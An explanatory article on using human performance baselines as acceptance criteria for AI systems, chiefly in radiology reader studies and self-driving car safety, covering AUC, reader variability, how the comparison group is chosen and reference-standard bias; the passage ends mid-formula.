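# Human performance baselines as acceptance criteria for AI systems

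## What a human baseline is and what it is asked to decide

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test given to an AI system. Regulators, developers and researchers compare AI systems with human baselines to decide whether a system is good enough to use and, more recently, whether it is capable enough to be dangerous. Such comparisons go back decades in medicine, especially in radiology, where doctors and software can assess the same images and a biopsy can often show which was right.

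A typical claim comes from *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), in which researchers tested a program called Pi on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 252 patients from six sites. They concluded that Pi "matches the performance" of radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team, which they could say because they treated a difference of up to 10% as acceptable. Pi did worse than the radiologists on all three measures reported for both. It flagged 95% of the patients who had a clinically significant cancer, against 99% for the radiologists, and cleared 67% of the patients who had none, against 73%. Its AUC, a summary of accuracy explained below, was 0.91 against 0.95.

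The study found only that, on these 252 patients, Pi fell short of the radiologists' original reports by less than the researchers were willing to accept. Someone who reads only the conclusion could wrongly infer that Pi is as accurate as a typical radiologist, that it would flag the same patients, that it would do equally well in any hospital, or even that a hospital could let it read scans alone.

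Even within one study, the verdict on an AI system can depend on the human baseline. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) first compared an AI system with 62 radiologists who read scans for the study, and the AI did better, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.86. They then compared it with the readings that hospitals had made in routine practice, where doctors knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At the same sensitivity, the AI had almost the same specificity (68.9% against 69.0%), and the researchers called it "comparable". The title of Radboudumc's press release, *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists* (2024), fits only the first comparison, although the second is closer to what a patient would otherwise get.

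### A measurement and a rule

The radiologists' AUC of 0.95 in the Pi study is a human baseline. The 10% allowance is part of an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed before the test that determines which results are good enough for a decision such as approval or release. A baseline can be wrong if researchers test too few readers or unsuitable ones. People can also disagree about a criterion because it depends on how much error somebody is willing to accept, which measurement can't settle. If the Pi researchers had allowed a shortfall of only 0.03 in AUC, the same scores would have failed.

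Some acceptance criteria require a human baseline, and others do not. The PI-RADS steering committee set out both kinds in *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* (2025). PI-RADS is the standard scale on which radiologists rate suspicion of cancer in prostate MRI. The paper requires a cancer detection rate of 40% to 70% for lesions that score 4 or higher, which a developer can check without recruiting radiologists. It also requires performance equal to or better than that of humans, which a developer can check only after someone has chosen the humans for comparison.

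The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that manufacturers put their success criteria in the study protocol and fix the endpoints before the evaluation starts. Otherwise, a manufacturer could see the results and then choose a definition of "as good as a radiologist" that its product meets.

### The parts of a reader study

The Pi researchers used existing reports. In a reader study, several clinicians (the readers) instead judge the same set of cases, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of a machine or another method. One example is the part of PI-CAI with 62 radiologists, who came from 45 centres in 20 countries and had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. The cases were 400 scans, 133 of them from patients with a clinically significant cancer. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate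 Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a follow-up study, gives a total of 6,174 readings. That is about 100 per radiologist, so a typical reader saw about a quarter of the cases.

A study judges its readers against a reference standard, the procedure that determines the right answer for each case. PI-CAI used tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up. The Pi researchers had less evidence and assumed that patients with a negative scan and no biopsy were free of cancer. This favours the radiologists, because a patient whose cancer they missed would usually be recorded as healthy. An earlier abstract on what appears to be the same 252 patients, in *Proceedings of the 22nd International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting and Annual Teaching* (2023), attributes the radiologists' 99% to "the assumed ground truth".

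Readers usually give ratings, and an operating threshold turns these into decisions by counting every case at or above it as positive. Radiologists rate suspicion from 1 to 5 on PI-RADS, while the PI-CAI system gave each scan a likelihood from 0 to 100. PI-CAI used a threshold of 3 for the radiologists. The follow-up protocol keeps 3 for patients whom doctors already suspect of having cancer and raises it to 4 for screening programmes.

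### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

In this invented example, one radiologist rates 100 patients on the five-point scale. Of these patients, 20 have the disease and 80 do not. The last two columns give the results if the radiologist treats that row's score and all higher scores as positive.

| Score | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
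| 5 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 100% | 0% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased. With the threshold at 3, that is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. At the same threshold, that is 24 + 32 = 56 out of 80, or 70%. The remaining 24 healthy patients are false alarms. If the radiologist raises the threshold to 4, false alarms fall from 24 to 8 and missed cancers rise from 2 to 6, even though the radiologist's skill at reading scans hasn't changed.

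The percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for this pair of numbers. At a threshold of 3, the radiologist classifies 74 of the 100 patients correctly, fewer than the 80 that someone would get right by calling every patient healthy without looking.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. For the radiologist in the table, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, passes through a sensitivity of 0.40 at a false-alarm rate of 0.025, 0.70 at 0.10, 0.90 at 0.30 and 0.95 at 0.60, and ends in the top right corner. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher rating than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Of the 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs in the table, the diseased case has the higher rating in 1,312 and the same rating in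 172, so the AUC is (1,312 + 86) / 1,600, or about 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Researchers can calculate an AUC without choosing a threshold, but a hospital still has to choose one. In PI-CAI the AI could find 6.8% more significant cancers than the average reader at the same specificity, or raise 50.4% fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. These are two points on the same curve, so a hospital could set the threshold for either gain, or for some of each, but could not have both in full. The 2024 press release from Radboudumc joins the two gains with the word "Additionally", which suggests that a hospital could have both in full.

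The follow-up study shows how much the threshold can matter. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*, reports AUCs between 0.84 and 0.89 for a newer version of the system in three groups of patients. At a threshold chosen for high specificity, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in a Swedish screening group, where its AUC was highest, but it also more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In a British screening group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found a similar number of significant cancers. For reasons like this, the FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside an ROC measure, and basing them on an explicit decision by each reader, such as whether to recall the patient.

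All of these figures come from samples, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the radiologist in the table, the interval around the sensitivity of 90% is wide, from roughly 70% to 97%, because the study included only 20 diseased patients. The interval for specificity, based on 80 patients without the disease, runs from about 59% to 79%. When two AUCs are compared, the interval for the difference between them bears on which is better, and it can exclude zero even if the separate intervals overlap. In PI-CAI, the interval for the AI's advantage over the radiologists started at 0.02, although the AI's own interval (0.87 to 0.94) overlapped with theirs (0.83 to 0.89).

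### What "as good as an expert" can mean

A claim of expert-level performance based on a set of human scores usually makes one of five statements. The most common is that the system equals or beats the average reader. Public accounts of this claim often omit the word "average". Radboudumc headlined a 2026 news item about software that assesses small lung nodules *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists*, although the item's opening says that the system outperformed "the average radiologist".

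A claim can instead give the share of readers whom the system beats. *A Narrative Review of Artificial Intelligence in MRI-Guided Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that Yu and colleagues built a prostate MRI system that outperformed 70% of radiologists. The other 30% did at least as well as the system, but the figure doesn't show how much better they were.

A more demanding claim is that the system equals the best human. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. The researchers recruited 24 baseliners, people who do a test's tasks to establish a human baseline, and had at least two of them attempt each task. The best attempts can come from different people, so perhaps no single person could reach the baseline on every task. The baseline also depends on how many people try, since another attempt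 at a task can raise it but never lower it.

In the Pi study, the system passes unless it is worse than the humans by more than a stated margin (statisticians call this non-inferiority). The last possibility is a fixed score, as in the steering committee's range for detection rates. That score may be based partly on what human experts achieve, but the test does not compare the system with people.

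One of these statements can easily be true while another is false. Suppose ten radiologists take the same test and achieve AUCs of 0.62, 0.70, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93. Their average is 0.84, and an AI system scores 0.85.

| Claim about the AI system | AUC it needs | Does 0.85 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At least equal to the average reader | 0.84 | Yes |
| Better than half of the readers | above 0.87 | No |
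| Equal to the best reader | 0.93 | No |
| No more than 0.05 below the average reader | 0.79 | Yes |
| No more than 0.05 below the best reader | 0.88 | No |
| At least a fixed score of 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

The system outperforms the average radiologist, even though seven of the ten radiologists do better than it does. Two weak readers pull the average down. Without them, the average would be 0.885, and the system would fall short of it. The same results could therefore be truthfully reported as a success or a failure for the AI, depending on whether it is compared with the average or with the individual radiologists.

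The follow-up to PI-CAI used another kind of baseline, based on agreement instead of accuracy. Under the protocol of Saha and colleagues, the AI passes if it agrees with the diagnoses of standard care at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, with a margin of 0.05. They chose agreement because many patients with negative scans never had a biopsy (about a third in one of the trials that supplied the scans and two thirds in another), so there was no firm answer to score against. Hall reports agreement in one group of 83% for the AI and 67.4% for radiologists. The protocol derives the radiologists' rate from the 62 PI-CAI readers, who had judged a different set of scans, and adjusts it for how common cancer was in each new group. The rate is therefore an estimate of how radiologists would have done, and not quite a human baseline in the sense of people taking the same test.

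### Two settings where the phrase carries weight

A comparison with doctors can help regulators decide whether to approve a medical device. The form of the comparison depends on what the device does. The FDA guidance covers software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to look at, so the usual baseline is doctors reading without the software, and the manufacturer has to show that doctors do better with it. Software that might read scans by itself can be compared directly with radiologists, but the average result can hide differences between hospitals. *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026) reports that in the follow-up to PI-CAI, the AI did as well as the average radiologist overall. Its performance was excellent in 32% of hospitals, average in 40% and less accurate in 28%. Approval based on the overall result would also cover the hospitals where the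 AI was less accurate.

For general-purpose AI, people use the comparison mainly to describe what a system can do, and they may mean very different people by "human". A system could therefore be far above one human baseline and far below another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking progress towards AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. *TasteVal* recruited specialists who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

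When an AI system matches experts on a test of dangerous abilities, the result is a reason for alarm rather than approval, but who the experts were matters just as much. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If developers describe the baseline as "expert", they should also report the participants' specific fields of expertise.

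## Which people stand for "an expert"

A study that compares a machine with "an expert" compares it with particular people, whose scores the researchers have reduced to a single number. The choice of people and the method of combining their scores can both change the result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists the AUCs of AI systems in 14 studies of mammograms (breast X-rays), but gives a human AUC from the same study for only three. In those three, the AI AUCs were 0.80, 0.83 and 0.84, and the human AUCs were 0.74, 0.93 and 0.81. The AI scored higher than the humans in two studies and much lower in the other, mostly because the human scores varied so much. The studies used different mammograms, which may explain part of the variation, but radiologists also differ a great deal when they read the same ones.

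### How much qualified readers differ

In 1994 Elmore and her colleagues asked ten radiologists to read the same 150 mammograms, 27 from women with confirmed breast cancer and 123 from women who showed no sign of it over three years of follow-up. The radiologists recommended immediate further tests for between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer. For the women without cancer, the range was 11% to 65%, so one radiologist would have sent about six times as many healthy women for tests as another. When the radiologists were compared in pairs, one advised routine follow-up and the other a biopsy in only 3% of comparisons. But for 25% of the women, at least two of the ten disagreed in this way.

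*Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994) scored the same ten radiologists on their diagnoses instead of their recommendations and found sensitivities from 37% to 85%. The radiologists with high sensitivity often recommended tests for many healthy women too. When all ten read the mammograms again five months later, they agreed with their own earlier readings more than they had agreed with one another, so momentary slips don't fully explain the differences between them.

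A larger, national sample gave a similar picture to the ten readers. At 50 accredited US centres, 108 radiologists read the same 79 screening mammograms. Their sensitivities spanned at least 40 percentage points, and the rates at which they recommended a biopsy for women without cancer spanned at least 45. Their AUCs varied by only about 11 points. The spread in sensitivity therefore seems to come more from where radiologists set their thresholds than from how well they can tell cancers from healthy tissue. A machine may beat a group of radiologists on sensitivity alone just because of where that group set its thresholds.

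Pathologists also disagree. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, gave 115 US pathologists 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240, and compared their 6,900 diagnoses with those of a panel of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue) and 87% for harmless tissue, but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). An AI system could match the pathologists' agreement rates in all four categories and still disagree with the panel on about half of the atypia cases.

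### Choosing the group

A professional qualification doesn't narrow this range much. Howard reports that, at the time of the ten-radiologist study, US accreditation required doctors who read mammograms to have a radiology certificate or two months of training, and to continue their education. It also recommended that they read at least 480 mammograms a year. None of these standards included a test of accuracy.

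Experience helps more, though less than one might expect. In the pathology study, pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, against 80% for those who saw 20 or more. Those with no academic post agreed 74% of the time, against 81% for those whose main job was at an academic centre. Elmore and colleagues also compared "experts" with the rest and found agreement of 79% against 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. They counted as an expert anyone who had completed a fellowship in breast pathology or who reported that colleagues considered them one. Only six of the 115 had done the fellowship, so the label rested mostly on what the pathologists believed about their own reputation.

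Sometimes years of practice matter much more than specialty. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers products approved in Japan, including one that helps doctors find aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Without the software, radiologists with less than five years' experience scored 0.65 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, like the AUC, and more experienced radiologists scored 0.80. Neurosurgeons' scores were similar, at 0.64 for those with less than six years' experience and 0.81 for the others. An AI system that scored 0.72 on these scans would be better than a junior specialist in either field and worse than a senior one. For another product in the review, three radiologists and seven non-specialists had almost the same score (0.713 and 0.714), so a claim to match specialists on that test would mean no more than a claim to match non-specialists.

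With only one or two readers in a category, even the direction of the difference between experienced and less experienced readers is unreliable. *Diagnostic performance of deep learning in ultrasound diagnosis of breast cancer*, another review, includes a study in which the AI had an AUC of 0.81, the same as an experienced reader and higher than a less experienced one (0.70). In a second study in that review, the less experienced reader scored 0.90 and the experienced one 0.89, and both outperformed the AI.

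Experience can also change how cautious radiologists are. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, a summary of US government-funded research, describes 24 radiologists in ordinary practice. Those who had trained more recently had two to four times as many false positives as older colleagues. A developer could therefore make an AI system's false positive rate look better by comparing it with recently trained radiologists.

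Recruitment then determines which members of the chosen group take part. For the pathology study, Elmore and colleagues approached 691 pathologists and found 146 ineligible. Another 156 never replied and 137 declined, which left 252. The researchers assigned half of these to this study, and 115 finished it. The participants resembled the others in age, sex and workplace size, but nobody could compare their accuracy. Dropout was much higher in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a study of mammograms in which 28 readers from 20 countries enrolled and only 14, from nine countries, completed the readings. Their experience ranged from one year to 28. If the readers who dropped out were busier or less confident than those who stayed, the remaining 14 would make an unusual baseline.

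The right comparison group depends on what the software will be used for. If a hospital wants software to read scans at night, when a junior doctor would otherwise read them alone, junior doctors are the right comparison. Outperforming them would be weak evidence that the software could replace the specialist who reads the same scans in the morning.

### Mean, median and best

After choosing the experts, researchers have to decide how to combine their scores. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested an AI system on X-rays of children who might have intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI's specificity was 81.7%. The three radiologists scored 55%, 87.2% and 89%, for a mean of 77.1% and a median of 87.2%. The AI beat the mean but not the median, although its differences from the two better radiologists could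 be due to chance. Its sensitivity was much higher than the radiologists' (81.7% against 49.7%), so the choice between mean and median matters here only for false alarms.

The mean is useful even when one weak reader lowers it. If a hospital assigned each child to one of these three radiologists at random, a healthy child would have a 77.1% chance of a correct result, which accounts for the possibility of getting the weak radiologist. The median instead describes a typical radiologist. A study can also use a percentile, such as the score that 90% of radiologists fall below, to compare a machine with a very good reader.

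A baseline set by the best performer, like TasteVal's, rises as researchers recruit more people. If the chance that one randomly chosen person falls below some level is *p*, the chance that *n* people all fall below it is *pⁿ*. For a level that 90% of people fall below, this is 81% for two people and 35% for ten. If skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), combining these chances across all levels gives the expected position of the best person, which for two people is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. The last column below applies these results to an invented profession with a mean AUC of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

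| People recruited | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of the profession below that level | AUC to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% | 0.91 |

An AI system with an AUC of 0.88 would probably beat the best of two people but lose to the best of five, so the result depends on how many people take part. A percentile doesn't depend on that number. The level that 90% of the profession falls below is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate more precise.

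The best score is also partly due to luck. If luck spread the scores as widely as skill does, the top scorer among ten people in the example would have a measured AUC of about 0.94 but would average about 0.89 on new cases.

### Pairs and panels

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the usual human result comes from a pair. The pair's accuracy depends on what happens when they disagree. The figures below assume that each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that the two make mistakes independently.

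| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 90% |
| Two readers, positive if either flags the case | 96% | 81% |
| Two readers, positive only if both flag it | 64% | 99% |
| Majority of three readers | 90% | 97% |

Combining two readers improves either sensitivity or specificity and worsens the other, while a majority vote of three improves both. A machine with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93% would outperform each of the three readers in the last row but do worse than their majority vote. In practice the gains are usually smaller, because a faint cancer that one radiologist misses is also hard for the next one to see.

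Real pairs of readers also differ in how much they gain from double reading. In *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996) formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of US radiologists. They estimated that a second reader would raise the average radiologist's true-positive rate by 8% to 14% and false-positive rate by 4% to 10%. With a second reader, some radiologists detected many more cancers with few extra false alarms, while others detected only a few more cancers with many extra false alarms. Adding a more experienced colleague did not necessarily help a less experienced one find more cancers. A claim that a machine matches double reading therefore needs to specify how disagreements are resolved and, ideally, rest on a comparison with many different pairs.

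### The study with 204 radiologists

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) shows how these choices can lead to opposite conclusions. The study tested eight commercial AI systems against 204 radiologists from 11 countries on mammograms, chest X-rays and fluorograms, which are chest images used for mass screening in some countries. Overall, the AI had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.96. Yet Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues also describe the AI as "noninferior" to the least experienced radiologists on mammograms and fluorograms, and to all radiologists on chest X-rays.

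The figure of 0.96 is the score of a panel, although the paper describes it as that of an average radiologist. Each radiologist rated 20, 50 or 80 images of one type on a five-point scale. The researchers took the median rating of each image, usually from at least five readers, and calculated one AUC from these medians instead of averaging the radiologists' individual AUCs. The median often removes one reader's mistake because the others got the case right, so the average individual would probably have scored lower.

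The AI's score of 0.87 is also a combined one. Four of the products read chest X-rays, two read fluorograms and two read mammograms, and the researchers adjusted the outputs to a common scale and averaged them for each image. No hospital could buy this combined system. Arzamasov and colleagues suggest using the radiologists' results as thresholds in acceptance tests for AI. A single product would then have to match a panel of radiologists, which is a much stricter requirement than matching one.

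A claim of non-inferiority needs a stated margin, and this study has none. It tested whether the two AUCs were equal and called the AI noninferior wherever the difference was not statistically significant (*p* ≥ 0.05). With few images, such a test can easily miss a large difference. The results for fluorograms, on which the AI had an AUC of 0.83 across all 162 images, show this clearly.

| Radiologists' experience | Images | Radiologists' AUC | *p*-value against the AI |
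|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 14 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 5 years | 42 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 5 to 10 years | 12 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Over 10 years | 27 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| All | 162 | 0.98 | below 0.01 |

By the same reasoning, the AI would be noninferior to the radiologists with five to ten years' experience, who had a perfect score. The claim about the least experienced group is based on 14 fluorograms and 15 mammograms (13 for breast specialists). The chest X-ray result is based on more images (90), but the AI's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the radiologists. The paper's discussion goes further and describes the AI as more accurate than novices, although the novices' overall AUC was 0.93 and the AI's was 0.87. The analysis also ignored differences between individual radiologists, so its confidence intervals are too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general.

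The AUCs of 0.87 and 0.96 show that the averaged AI products did worse than panels of radiologists on these images. The study does not show that any product is as good as a junior radiologist.

### The careful driver and the average driver

Driving raises the same question on a much larger scale, because most adults drive and many sometimes drive badly. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and they should make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. The first aim compares the vehicles with a select group of drivers, while the second takes in all drivers, including drunk ones, because it compares the roads with what they would be like without the vehicles.

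*Automated vehicles* (June 2026), the government's consultation on draft principles, treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted. It proposes that any data used to compare a vehicle with humans should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed the law, had considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver.

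Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with the average for all human drivers because it wants to measure the cars' effect on current road safety. This is close to the second aim of the British law. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower. Waymo reports no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

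In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) estimated the crash rate of a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, using data from recording equipment in the cars of more than 3,500 US drivers. Model driving made up about 18.7% of all driving but only 12.3% of crashes, so driving as a whole was about 1.5 times as risky (0.187 / 0.123). The overall rate was 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, including very minor ones, so the rate for a model driver would be about 1,347, or 33% lower. Almost all of the difference came from attention. Attentive drivers had a rate of 1,350, while excluding only drunk driving lowered the overall rate to 2,010.

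The two standards give different results for any car with between 1,347 and 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. A car with 1,600 would crash 21% less often than the average driver and 19% more often than a model driver. Replacing average drivers with such cars would make the roads safer, as the second aim of the Act requires, but the cars would not meet the first.

Waymo's reported rate is well below this range. If careful drivers also had a third fewer injury crashes, their rate in Waymo's cities would be about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. Goodall's ratio may not hold for injuries, because his data include many minor bumps. But Waymo's cars would do worse than careful drivers only if careful drivers had more than 82% fewer injury crashes than average.

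Even the average driver is a different benchmark in each city. The human rate Waymo uses for injury crashes runs from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, partly because some streets are harder to drive on. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The result also depends on the method. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counts only crashes with injuries and adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

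These figures also don't show how Waymo would compare with a driver who never causes an accident, because they count crashes regardless of fault. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, gives a hint. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The advantage is larger in the type of crash where the Waymo car would more often be at fault.

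Another way to set a high standard is to use a percentile, such as requiring a car to be safer than 99% of drivers. Goodall points out that crashes are too rare for this. The study he used recorded 1,148 crashes among 3,546 drivers, so a large share of drivers had none, and a car held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

The British government decided against a numerical target, partly because the first fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Its draft instead describes the behaviour of a careful and competent driver, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Officials can test this behaviour before a vehicle has driven millions of miles. A car that rarely crashes could still fail by responding badly to an ambulance, which the draft covers under a separate principle.

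## How the right answer is fixed, and whom that favours

A reader study counts an answer as right if it matches the reference standard, which Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, describe as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. That method can still be wrong about many patients. Its mistakes can affect doctors' and machines' scores differently, so the choice of reference standard can hide a machine's advantage or create one.

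### From biopsy to one person's opinion

The usual options are listed here, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Biopsy for suspicious cases, follow-up for the rest | The needle can miss the cancer, and the follow-up can be too short |
| Later outcome alone, such as a diagnosis within two years | The disease may have started after the test |
| Panel of experts who settle their disagreements | The experts may all miss the same cases |
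| One expert's label | It includes that person's slips and habits |

Biopsies alone cannot establish the right answer for every case, because doctors do not take tissue from people who seem healthy. A study limited to biopsied patients would leave out the lesions that doctors had recognised as harmless from the image. Studies of screening mammograms therefore usually combine biopsies for positive readings with two years of follow-up for negative ones, according to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. Even a biopsy result depends on a pathologist's opinion, as the disagreements over atypia showed.

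The lower half of the ranking is less secure. In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and 50 from people with a normal CT scan. Ten chest radiologists read them, and the researchers turned the readings into five reference standards. The most experienced radiologist alone found 70.2% of the cancers, a majority vote of seven found 68.8%, and panels of two and three who discussed their readings found 62.2% and 60.4%. The single expert raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.2% against 98% to 100% for the panels. Even the best standard found only 72.6% of the cancers, with no false alarms. It used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers the likely truth from the pattern of agreement among all ten radiologists.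 The study had only one discussion panel of each size, which is too few to conclude that discussion makes experts worse.

Researchers often judge panels by their consistency. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 chest X-rays to find which method gave the most agreement and the most reproducible labels. But labels can be reproducible and still wrong, for example if a panel always overlooks tumours behind the heart.

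A reference standard can also measure something slightly different from what a study is meant to test. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, discusses studies in which experts label the same dental X-ray that the software reads. Comparing the software with those labels can show that it finds the dark areas experts see, but not that it detects the disease, which may be present without a visible dark area.

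Chest X-ray studies face the same difficulty when they use a better test to determine the right answer. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, CT scans established which abnormalities were present, and radiologists then decided which were visible on the X-ray. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* compared seven products. In that study, 1.6% of patients had confirmed lung cancer, but only 1.4% had a tumour that was visible on the X-ray in retrospect. Leaving out invisible tumours seems fair, since no one can report what an image doesn't show, but it also means that a machine gets no credit for detecting a tumour too faint for people to see.

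Many studies don't give readers enough detail to judge any of this. In *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms*, Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 papers on 24 AI products for detecting lung cancer and found that 37% of the studies did not fully report the ground truth and 66% had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The studies also differed in which abnormalities they counted, who sat on the expert panels and how the panels settled disagreements, so two products with the same published sensitivity may have been measured against quite different standards.

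### When the reader helps to set the answer

Incorporation bias arises when the answers of a reader or machine under test help determine the reference standard. Obuchowski (2022), in *Recognizing and Controlling Bias*, gives the example of AI software that helps radiologists find liver lesions. Suppose the researchers pool the findings of the study's readers and the AI, and experts then decide which are real. A lesion that the readers and the AI all overlooked never reaches the experts, so it can't count as a miss. Obuchowski proposes giving the experts unmarked images instead.

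In the extreme case, one side can't be wrong. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* compared software called ChestEye with chest radiologists and used reports by chest radiologists as the reference standard, so the software could at best equal them.

The FDA recommends that the clinicians who set the reference standard not also be readers in the study. A study with few specialists may have to compromise. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* judged each of three readers against the other two and dropped any case on which those two disagreed. No reader could then influence the answers they were judged against, but the dropped cases were probably among the hardest.

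Verification bias arises when the result of one test determines who gets the definitive test. Suppose that 100 patients in a study have cancer, and that a radiologist and an AI system each find 80 of them, 70 of whom both find. Each therefore finds 10 that the other misses. If only the patients whom the radiologist flagged have a biopsy, the study confirms 80 cancers. The radiologist appears to have found all of them and the AI only 70, a sensitivity of 87.5%. If the researchers also count everyone without a biopsy as healthy, they record the 10 cancers that only the AI found as false alarms. The bias is a particular problem when developers test AI on records from past screening, where radiologists' readings decided who had a biopsy.

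### A perfect reader against an imperfect reference

A reference standard that is right 95% of the time can make a perfect reader look poor. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, a standard with 95% sensitivity and specificity labels 95 of the diseased patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones as diseased. A perfect reader flags only the 100 diseased patients, so when scored against this standard the reader appears to miss 45 of 140 cases, a sensitivity of 68%.

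| | Reference says diseased | Reference says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader flags | 95 | 5 |
| Perfect reader clears | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 140 | 860 |

The reader's measured sensitivity is 95 / 140, or 68%, and measured specificity is 855 / 860, or 99.4%. All 45 apparent misses are healthy people, and all five apparent false alarms are people with the disease.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives general formulas for this effect, on the assumption that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently. Write *a* for the share of reference-positive patients who really have the disease (95 / 140 here) and *b* for the share of reference-negative patients who really don't (855 / 860). Sherwin's formulas then reduce to:

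- measured sensitivity = *a* × true sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − true specificity)
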